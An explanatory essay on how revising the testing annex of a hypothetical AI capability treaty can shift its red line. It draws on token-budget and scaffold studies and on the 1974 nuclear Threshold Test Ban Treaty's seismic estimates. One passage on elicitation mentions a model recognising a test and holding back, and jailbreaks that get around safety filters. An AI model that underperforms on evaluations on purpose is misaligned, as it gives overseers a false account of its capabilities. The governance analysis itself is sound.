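# When revising an AI testing protocol amounts to changing the red line it enforces

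## Red lines, testing protocols and the ways a treaty can change

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could forbid models above a certain level of dangerous ability, state that level in the treaty text, and leave the method of measuring it to a technical annex. States often split treaties on technical subjects this way because methods become outdated faster than obligations. But when evaluators improve the method, a model that passed the old test can fail the new one, even though neither the model nor the limit in the treaty has changed.

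The following clause is invented, and so are all the figures that go with it:

> States Parties shall not permit any model whose 50% time horizon on the listed tasks exceeds 180 minutes, as determined under Annex A.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, here half the time. Suppose the listed tasks come from offensive hacking, and a company in one member state has built a model that is legal because it reaches only 150 minutes under the first version of Annex A. Two years later, a panel of experts rewrites Annex A to give models better tools and a larger computing budget during the test. The same model, unchanged, now reaches 210 minutes, and the company's government has to ban it.

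Did that government agree to the ban? It accepted a limit of 180 minutes, and it accepted the words "as determined under Annex A", knowing that experts would update the annex from time to time. But its parliament may well have approved the treaty on the understanding that models like this one would stay legal, and nobody asked parliament again. Keeping the old test has its own cost, since a model that every specialist knows to be capable of three and a half hours of skilled hacking then keeps its clean verdict. (A revision can also loosen the line. Had the experts adopted stricter scoring, some banned models would have dropped back under 180 minutes, and the complaint would come from the states that wanted them banned.)

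### What a capability red line is

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines a red line as an internationally agreed prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit in any circumstances. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, manage the campaign, which began in September 2025. Some of its examples limit what people may do with AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others limit how the system itself may behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a model that must refuse to help with biological weapons however a user phrases the request.

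A capability red line is stricter than a limit on behaviour. A model that could design a weapon but always refused to would comply with a limit on behaviour and still breach a limit on capability. The campaign's example on self-replication is closer to a limit on capability. It would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation, which would cover a system that had never tried to do either.

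Any red line needs to be precise enough to test against. The OECD-hosted essay recommends starting with two boundaries, one for behaviour that is clearly acceptable and one for behaviour that is clearly not, and then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This is difficult for "power-seeking", because an AI system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job is hard to tell apart from one gathering power for its own ends. It is easier for self-replication, because copying leaves identifiable traces. The threshold is the number or level at which a model counts as having crossed the red line, and in the sample clause it is 180 minutes.

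AI companies were using thresholds before the campaign began. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) was a primer on pledges of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and at the Seoul AI summit that year leading companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A company that sets its own threshold can also change the test for it, and the worst it faces is criticism. All parties to a treaty share its threshold, so changing the test becomes a legal matter between them.

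### What a testing protocol contains, and what a failed test proves

A testing protocol is the written set of rules for testing a model. In the sample treaty it fills Annex A, and the two versions might look like this:

| Part of Annex A | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 hacking tasks, from 5 minutes to 16 hours long | The same 100 tasks |
| Tools | Command line | Command line, web search, a file for notes |
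| Token budget per task | 1 million | 10 million |
| Attempts per task | 5, averaged | 5, averaged |
| Scoring | Automatic check of the end result | The same check |
| Statistics | Central estimate from a fitted curve | The same method |
| Result for the company's model | 150 minutes | 210 minutes |
| Verdict | Compliant | In breach |

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the token budget limits how many it may use on one task before the test stops. The tools row describes part of the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps.

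To get from a hundred tasks to one number, evaluators fit a curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer. A common shape is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length in minutes, b controls how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. With b set to 1, the company's model succeeds on three-hour tasks 45.5% of the time under the first protocol and 53.8% of the time under the revised one. A gain of about eight percentage points on tasks of that length is all that separates a legal model from a banned one. The "50%" in the clause matters just as much. On the revised curve the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 52 minutes, so a clause with the same 180 minutes and an 80% rate would leave it far inside the limit.

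Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, better tools, a larger computing budget or further training. Evaluators need it because failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, provided the evaluators have ruled out luck and leaked answers. A failure shows only that the model did not manage this task with these tools, this budget and these instructions. It may have run out of tokens halfway, misread a badly written prompt, or recognised the test and held back. It may also have refused because of safety training that somebody with a copy of the model could later remove.

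Sometimes the evaluators stopped too early. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The protocol has to specify whether one success in ten counts as being able to do the task. The answer ought to depend on the danger, since an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success.

The OECD-hosted essay makes a related point about jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safety filters. People find them by intensive, directed search, so an error rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide for regulators to what a determined person will get out of the model. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same limitation. A verdict of "compliant" means that nobody following Annex A got the model past 180 minutes, but a team with more money or a better scaffold might have. Conscientious evaluators will therefore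 want to revise the protocol whenever elicitation improves, and most such revisions will raise the measured results.

### How states become bound, and how they change what binds them

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signature closes the negotiation and, if ratification is still to come, commits the state to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state formally accepts the treaty's obligations when it ratifies. In many countries, the government cannot ratify an important treaty until parliament has approved the text. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

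Amending a treaty means following its full amendment procedure, which normally includes a new round of ratification. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This protects parties, but the process can take years, which is too slow for updating a list of software tools.

Many treaties therefore have a simpler procedure for changing their annexes. A technical body or a conference of the parties adopts the new annex, the secretariat notifies every state, and the change takes effect after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless states object. Depending on the treaty, an objection either blocks the change for everyone or exempts only the state that objected. By ratifying the treaty, states consented in advance to annexes that nobody had yet written. The difficulty with Annex A is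 deciding how far that advance consent extends.

Lawyers distinguish procedural rules, which govern how inspectors check compliance, from substantive rules, which govern what states must do or refrain from doing. Giving laboratories 60 days instead of 30 to submit their results is clearly procedural, and replacing "180 minutes" with "129 minutes" is clearly substantive. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million looks procedural, since it concerns only the conduct of the test. But the company's model gained 40% from the revision, and if every other model did too, the new test with a limit of 180 minutes would ban exactly the same models as the old test with a limit of about 129.

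### Where red-line proposals stand in December 2026

No binding international agreement contains a capability threshold. The Global Call asked governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and for it to be operational by then, with robust enforcement. With less than four weeks left, governments are far from reaching one. The organisers had also outlined a more modest goal for the end of the year, a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement that would open the way to negotiations. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, has been open for signature since September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The campaign describes the convention as "essentially technology-neutral".

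Governments have gone further in non-binding declarations. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from twenty states and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore a new international institution. One of its tasks would be to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This would require thresholds and an accepted way to tell when a model has crossed one, but the call contains neither. Crossing a threshold would also lead only to a meeting, a much milder consequence than a ban.

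Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris declaration of 9 November (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most advanced ones, with methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The signatories have therefore agreed to tests that will keep changing before agreeing on any red line for those tests to enforce.

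Two weeks later, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The obstacle is mostly political. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI. His summit with President Xi that month produced a plan to keep talking and to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). The two countries build most of the leading models, so a capability threshold that neither accepted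 would not cover most of those models.

People outside government have written detailed draft treaties, and two of these avoid much of the elicitation problem by drawing their main line at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to the treaty's agency in advance, including runs by companies within their jurisdiction. The treaty's own bodies could revise both the compute limits and the annexes, which would contain most of the technical details.

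Counting operations is easier than eliciting abilities, but it still requires a rule. The draft converts operations to a standard 16-bit format or counts them as they are, whichever gives the higher figure. A different counting rule would move that line, just as a bigger token budget moves the 180-minute one. A fixed compute limit also becomes a worse proxy for danger over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, warned in its *Summary* (2026) of a similar draft agreement that better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the amount of training a lethal system would need. The *Tentative Draft* does consider tested ability in one article, which would let the treaty's agency halt a training run if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but that article sets no numerical threshold for "worrisome".

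Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty instead. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, AI development would pause if AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, determined that the risks had become unacceptable. The institutes' finding would itself be the red line, so any change in how they test could bring the pause forward or delay it.

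## Does the treaty's line name an ability or a test result?

The sample clause bans any model "whose 50% time horizon on the listed tasks exceeds 180 minutes, as determined under Annex A". A lawyer can read the last five words in two ways. The time horizon could be a fact about the model, with Annex A as the agreed way of finding it out, or it could be whatever number the Annex A procedure produces. The difference matters to the company whose model went from 150 minutes to 210 when the experts improved the test. On the first reading, the model had been over the line for two years without anyone knowing, while on the second it was legal until the day the new annex took effect.

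### Three ways to write the clause

Drafters can remove the ambiguity. An *ability clause* forbids the ability itself and treats the test as evidence of it:

> States Parties shall not permit any model able to succeed half the time at hacking tasks that take a skilled person more than 180 minutes. Results under Annex A shall be evidence of that ability.

Under this wording, a stronger test changes only what states know. The old result of 150 minutes was an underestimate, and the company's government can't complain that anyone moved the line, though it could fairly ask not to be blamed for a breach that nobody could have detected. The example commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's primer works this way, since a company or regulator first identifies a "tripwire capability" and then looks for tests of it. An obvious weakness is that "able" doesn't specify which tools or how much computing the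 model can use. Loose wording can also help a developer evade the rule. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, warns that when industry standards lack clear, measurable definitions, it is easy to reinterpret a rule so that the next, more powerful model passes.

A *conditional clause* still names an ability, but it states the circumstances in which the ability counts:

> States Parties shall not permit a model if an actor spending up to $100 on computing per attempt could obtain from it a 50% time horizon above 180 minutes on the listed tasks. Results under Annex A shall be evidence of what such an actor could obtain.

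Suppose the model costs $5 per million tokens to run. The first version of Annex A allowed one million tokens per attempt, or $5 of computing, and the revised version allows ten million, or $50. Both are within the clause's $100 limit. The revision therefore corrected an underestimate, because the attacker in the clause could always have bought ten million tokens and the old test allowed only one million. A third version with 100 million tokens would cost $500 per attempt. Its results would apply to an attacker with more money than the one states agreed to guard against, so using them for verdicts would change the rule.

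If the price of tokens fell by 90%, 100 million of them would cost $50, and the third version would fit the clause. A model could cross the line because computing had become cheaper, with no change to the model or the treaty. Some negotiators will want that, because cheap computing does make a model more dangerous. They should write the condition in dollars, while those who want a line that doesn't change with prices should write it in tokens.

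A *score clause* makes the test result the thing that states forbid:

> States Parties shall not permit any model that scores above 180 minutes under Annex A.

Under the score clause, the score is itself the treaty's line rather than evidence of an ability. If the testers followed the protocol correctly, 150 minutes was the right answer under the old annex, and a result of 210 under the new annex doesn't discredit it, because the revision replaced one rule with another. This wording is rigid, but everyone can tell what the rule is. Closed-door sessions at the 2025 Athens Roundtable looked for diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable" thresholds, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), and the score clause is the easiest of the three wordings to measure and enforce. It is also the most likely to leave a model with a passing verdict long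 after specialists have stopped believing it.

Some proposals put off this choice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a training-compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models. An auditor deciding whether a model is too dangerous will still need to know whether the standard is an ability or a test score.

### Which version of the annex counts

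A score clause also has to specify which version of the annex it means. A fixed reference binds states to Annex A as it stood at signature. The experts may publish a better method, but it does not affect verdicts until the parties amend the treaty. A moving reference binds states to Annex A as updated from time to time. The choice matters much less under an ability clause, because a good test would be evidence even if it were not in any annex.

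The sample clause refers only to "Annex A", without specifying a version. Since the same treaty sets up a panel to revise that annex, the natural reading is that the clause refers to the current version, but a state would have some basis for arguing that it refers to the original. Adding "as it stood on the date of signature" or "as updated under Article 12" would prevent that dispute.

Moving references differ in how openly they move the line. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states negotiate a new organisation, one of whose jobs would be to "update the Moratorium Threshold and Danger Threshold". Everybody would see the new number and could argue about it. An updated test is harder to notice, because the treaty still reads 180 minutes the morning after. (A complaint of this kind reached the EU's courts over emissions testing for cars.)

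The broadest moving reference would drop the annex and refer to "the best available elicitation". This would solve the problem of stale tests, but the rule could then change without anyone adopting a change. When a panel updates an annex, there is a text, a date and usually a period for objections. Under "best available", a research group could make a legal model illegal just by publishing a better scaffold. Governments that accepted this wording would lose notice and the chance to object, and could no longer tell a company whether the model it is building will be lawful next year. The wording would also favor states with the best evaluators, since they would usually be the ones to show what the best elicitation is. They could even keep a method private until it was useful against a rival's model. Tying the phrase to a list that the technical body publishes every January would fix most of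 this, but the test could be up to a year old.

### When reading a treaty turns into rewriting it

Parties to a treaty often need to settle what its words mean, and international law lets them do so without a new round of ratification. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context (including the annexes) and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) requires them also to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it, and of any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning.

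Articles 39 to 41 cover the separate matter of changing the treaty. The parties can amend it by agreement. Unless the treaty has its own procedure, they must notify every contracting state of the proposal and let each one take part in the decision. A smaller group can also modify the treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty doesn't address this, they can still do so as long as the change doesn't affect the other parties' rights and obligations or undermine the treaty's purpose. Twelve of forty members could probably adopt the tougher Annex A for themselves, but it would be much harder for them to adopt a softer one, because their models could endanger everyone else.

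Parties may disagree about whether a new testing method interprets the treaty or amends it. *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (UN General Assembly, 2019) contains thirteen conclusions on later agreements and practice, drawn up in 2018 by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law. Conclusion 7 sets out a presumption that parties who agree on how to apply a treaty intend to interpret it, not amend it. It adds that states have not generally recognised a power to amend treaties through practice alone. Defenders of a revision can cite the presumption, but opponents can answer that if the treaty's text doesn't support the new meaning, years of using the new test won't make that meaning binding.

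Interpretation can take a treaty's rule quite far from the ordinary meaning of its text. The International Law Commission (2018) gives the example of charter flights in its commentary. On its ordinary meaning, Article 5 of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation does not seem to require a charter flight to get permission before landing on the way. But states have demanded permission for so long that they now generally accept that the article requires it. Lawyers still call this interpretation, even though practice made the rule stricter than its words suggest.

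Two older cases in the commentary are closer to Annex A, because both concerned how to measure something. The first was a dispute over how customs officers should value goods under a 1906 treaty on Morocco. The International Court of Justice found that the officers had used every available method, not always consistently, and concluded that the treaty laid down no strict rule. In 1960 the Court had to decide which states were the "largest ship-owning nations", a phrase that determined the membership of a maritime safety committee. It could count the tonnage registered in each country or the tonnage owned by that country's nationals, and it chose registered tonnage because states had relied on it in applying other parts of the same treaty. When a treaty names a quantity but not how to measure it, a court may find that several measures are acceptable or that only one is. The court will rely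 heavily on how the parties have applied the treaty, which is a reason for delegates to keep records of what they thought the first version of Annex A was measuring.

It also matters who adopts the new test. Under Conclusion 11, the legal effect of a decision by a conference of the parties depends first on the powers the treaty gives the conference. A decision can also count as an agreement on interpretation if it expresses "agreement in substance" between the parties, whatever the procedure. Consensus is therefore not enough if some delegations thought they were approving a practical guide and others thought they were settling what "time horizon" means. The Commission notes that such decisions often just offer states a range of practical options.

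A panel of experts has even less authority. The International Law Commission does not treat the acts of technical bodies that advise a conference as the practice of the parties. Under its Conclusion 13, which covers treaty bodies whose experts serve in a personal capacity, a state's silence alone is not grounds for presuming that the state accepts such a body's interpretation. If the sample treaty lets its panel rewrite Annex A and counts silence as consent after 90 days, the panel's power comes from the treaty's own procedure, not from the general law of interpretation.

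### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows that a line can stay the same when the way of measuring it changes. The treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, forbids underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Measurement had little to do with the choice of number. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 overnight because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits.

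The treaty limits a physical quantity, explosive yield, but not how to measure it, so it works like an ability clause. Each side meant to check the other from a distance, mainly with seismometers. An explosion sends pressure waves through the Earth. Analysts average the strength of these waves over many stations to get a magnitude, then convert that into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The Americans had fitted their formula largely to tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. This kind of error had already appeared in 1965, when analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test on an Alaskan island and got 300 kilotons.

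Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. American estimates of Soviet tests soon came out well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the US government began to correct for geology by subtracting 0.2 from the Soviet magnitudes. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, argued that the evidence supported a correction of 0.35 to 0.45. Their formula for yield Y, in kilotons, from a magnitude m measured in Nevada is

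log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

The scale is logarithmic, so subtracting a quarter of a unit from m roughly halves the estimated yield. After the treaty took effect, the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests reached 6.2. For a test of that size the formula gives:

| Correction for geology | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (US government, 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
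| 0.45 (best value for the Kazakhstan site) | 173 kilotons |

The government kept its own constants secret, so the official estimates will have differed somewhat. But the same explosion could appear to be four times the legal limit or only slightly over it, depending on a single correction.

Evernden and Marsh write that the government never explained why it adopted only half the correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the scientific panel that advised it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That caution is defensible for an intelligence agency, but it made tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

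In January 1986, over the objections of a senior Pentagon official, the CIA adopted a new method that lowered its estimates of Soviet test yields by about 20 per cent (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*). Some tests still came out above the limit, but within the margin of error. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, combined measurements of two kinds of seismic wave and found only five Soviet tests at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and mid-1988 with estimates above 150 kilotons, ranging from 157 to 170. He judged all five consistent with compliance, although he couldn't rule out an excess of 10 per cent or less. Evernden had been defending his own research from the early 1970s, but the later work supported it.

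The limit stayed at 150 kilotons throughout. The United States could correct its arithmetic without anyone's permission, but it needed Soviet consent for a new way of collecting data. President Reagan wanted to measure explosions on site, with a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and The New York Times (1986) reported that he insisted Moscow accept new ways of checking compliance before the treaties took effect. The two governments negotiated these as new protocols to the treaty. When they tried the cable method on an American test in 1988, it gave 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department still declared the test "in conformity" with the limit, and Soviet seismologists, measuring from far away, put it at 140. If the treaty had contained a score clause that named the cable method, this result would have put the United States in breach.

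Some critics at the time disputed that only the arithmetic had changed. *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, a newspaper column written eight years after the signing, dated the recalibration to 1978 and described it as "in effect doubling the size of permitted test explosions". According to the column, Soviet tests then grew and intelligence experts suspected a leak. The column's account has some support, since Sykes found that the Soviet Union tested nothing above 120 kilotons at the Kazakhstan site between July 1973 and June 1979, but exceeded that size afterwards. The legal limit had not changed, but the size of explosion that would prompt an American accusation had, and a government that knows how its rival measures explosions will care about both. AI companies would presumably also build up to whatever the current test allows.

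An ability clause also leaves open how sure a state must be before it alleges a breach. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* set out the sceptics' view that the treaty was basically unverifiable, because seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or below, and about the same chance of being estimated above 600, so a state that cheated could not count on the error to hide it. But this reply applies only to random error. The mistake over geology pushed every estimate of a Soviet test in the same direction, and averaging more readings would not have revealed it.

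### Does a model have a yield?

An explosion releases a certain amount of energy whether or not anybody measures it, and better instruments narrowed the range of estimates for that amount. The best sign that the amount doesn't depend on the measurement is that independent methods converge. When Sykes estimated the yields of 66 explosions from two kinds of wave, the results typically agreed to within about 14 per cent, and they also fitted yields that Soviet scientists had published.

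Better elicitation, by contrast, mostly pushes the result up and may never settle on a number, since a model's ability looks more like a curve that rises with the computing budget. The 150 minutes and the 210 minutes in the sample case could both be accurate, one for a million tokens and the other for ten million. In that case, the model has no single real time horizon unless a budget is specified. Asking for the most that anyone could get out of the model with unlimited resources wouldn't help, because somebody with unlimited resources could keep training it until it was a different model.

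The nuclear negotiators' task was also easier because they limited explosions rather than warheads. Many American weapons had a full yield well above 150 kilotons, and the laboratories legally continued to test some of them at reduced yield. A treaty on what warheads could do would have raised the same questions as an AI treaty, including which design changes to assume. The nearest AI equivalent to the 1974 treaty would be a limit on behaviour, meaning what a model actually does on a given occasion.

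Nuclear states still run into trouble when they disagree about what a line means rather than what a test measured. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, contrasts the "zero-yield" standard that the United States upholds with a 2020 State Department finding that Russian experiments had produced some nuclear yield. If one government considers a tiny yield a forbidden test and another does not, an accurate seismometer won't resolve their disagreement.

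Part of the comparison carries over to AI. A tool may crash halfway through a task, or an automatic checker may reject correct answers. Like the Nevada formula applied to Kazakhstan, these faults give wrong measurements of something the parties have already agreed to measure. Fixing them leaves an ability clause or a conditional clause unchanged. But under a strict score clause, if the faulty checker is written into Annex A, states have agreed to the faulty score, and fixing the checker changes the limit. A treaty limit written as a seismic magnitude would have depended on local geology in the same way. On Evernden and Marsh's formula, a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada produces a magnitude of about 5.7, and in Kazakhstan an explosion of only about 40 kilotons would have reached it. A scaffold that happens to suit one company's models could create a similar inequality between states.

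Raising the token budget from one million to ten million is not a repair of this sort, and the plain ability clause doesn't settle which budget is right. A ban on hacking ability is meant to protect against realistic attackers, so a court could reasonably read "able" as able in the hands of such an attacker. That reading would exclude both a test with no tools and a test with a billion-dollar budget. But both versions of Annex A fall well between those extremes, and the word "able" gives no reason to prefer either. Whoever writes the annex will have to pick the budget, and that choice will decide whether the company's model is legal. If negotiators want to decide that themselves, they need to specify the attacker's budget and tools in the clause.

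## Which parts of a testing protocol move the result

The panel in the sample treaty changed the token budget and the tools at the same time, so it's unclear which change raised the model's result from 150 minutes to 210. A delegate classifying the revision needs to know, because adding a notes file looks routine, but a tenfold increase in the budget doesn't. Researchers have measured several parts of a protocol separately, mostly on software and hacking tasks, and the effects range from almost nothing to a sevenfold increase.

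### Token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a main set of self-contained hacking tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps this limit so that results stay comparable over time, although it knows the limit understates what the models can do.

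In March 2026 AISI published results from tests without that restraint. It and Irregular, a company that runs similar tests, had given models far larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

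Later in the year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* converted gains of this kind into time horizons at 80% success. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. At the frontier it went from roughly 2 hours to 14. Suppose a treaty had drawn its line at four hours, with the same 80% success rate:

| Token budget per task | Frontier models | One recent model |
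|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours: compliant | 40 minutes: compliant |
| 10 million (interpolated) | 5 hours: in breach | 1.5 hours: compliant |
| 50 million | 14 hours: in breach | 4 hours: too close to call |

Under the middle row's assumption that the horizon grows by the same factor each time the budget doubles, the frontier models cross the line at about 7 million tokens. Every row uses the same models, tasks and four-hour limit.

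The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond AISI's longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. This hardly matters for a four-hour line, since the result would be the same if the true figure were eight hours. The recent model is harder to judge, because a model estimated at "around 4 hours" could be on either side of the line.

Budgets have this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week of work runs into billions. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that decide a time horizon. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network that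 would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. By this measure, the one million tokens in the first version of Annex A are too few for a fair attempt at most three-hour tasks. (The invented model passes 45.5% of them anyway, which makes it unusually frugal.)

Other subjects don't all behave like hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models dated from May 2025 to March 2026 and all used the same simple scaffold. They ran each model on each task five times without telling it whether its answers were right and five times with that information. They measured the gain from a bigger budget, from letting the model submit new answers after its first, and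 from splitting the full budget into ten separate attempts and counting a success if any of them worked.

| Benchmark | Budget, from typical to tested | Gain from budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
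| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

All gains are in points out of 100, averaged over the models. They overlap, so adding them up would count some of the improvement more than once. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve tasks. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for the last two columns the researchers counted any answer above the median score as a success.

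Scores on HealthBench levelled off within its usual budget, and 600 times as many tokens barely raised them. AISI suggests this is because extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. Scores on the two software benchmarks look flat as well, but mainly because evaluators already give them large budgets. When AISI started from one million tokens instead, going to ten million raised performance on them by about 25%. A delegate who hears that a larger budget "adds one point" should ask what the budget was before.

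### Attempts and feedback

On HealthBench, giving one attempt more tokens did not raise the score, but replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised it from 50 to 78 (last column of the table). A panel that has shown that tokens no longer matter therefore hasn't shown that its test captures everything the model can do. On FrontierMath, however, splitting the budget lowered the scores of the three newest models because each attempt became too short.

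Telling a model whether each answer is right also raises its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Whether a protocol should provide it depends on the danger being tested. An attacker breaking into a computer can see whether the exploit worked, so telling the model is realistic. Somebody following a model's laboratory advice may not find out whether it worked until weeks later, or ever. Crediting a model with its best answer raises a similar problem, because a novice given ten answers may not be able to pick out the one that is correct. McFadyen and colleagues scored answers this way, and success fell on most benchmarks when they counted the first or last answer instead.

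Attackers can't always retry as often as they like. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was preparing to release for anyone to download. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises at least once. Somebody searching public source code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but somebody trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably couldn't. This is a reason to set different attempt limits for different kinds of hacking.

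### Scaffold, tools and memory

Estimates of how much a scaffold changes a model's score vary. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, the scaffold made by the model's own developer. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office and research tasks. The largest difference was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, but it shrinks to 14 if runs affected by a software fault count as failures instead of being excluded. The weakest scaffold also had different tools from the others, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, but they didn't at the harder level.

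Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a much smaller scaffold effect. On a repaired version of the software benchmark, switching among three scaffolds changed two strong models' scores by only 0.9 and 1.7 points, and a weaker model's by 7.5. But the strong models were already solving about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. Small samples also make scaffold effects harder to distinguish from run-to-run variation. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted one model's result by four tasks out of fifteen, but rerunning another model with no change to its set-up shifted its result by two.

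Scaffolds also change how much a model can do with a given token budget. One of the strong models used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, for nearly the same score. Under a tight token limit, replacing the second scaffold with the first would work much like doubling the budget. A panel could therefore effectively loosen the budget by changing the tools row of Annex A, without changing the budget row.

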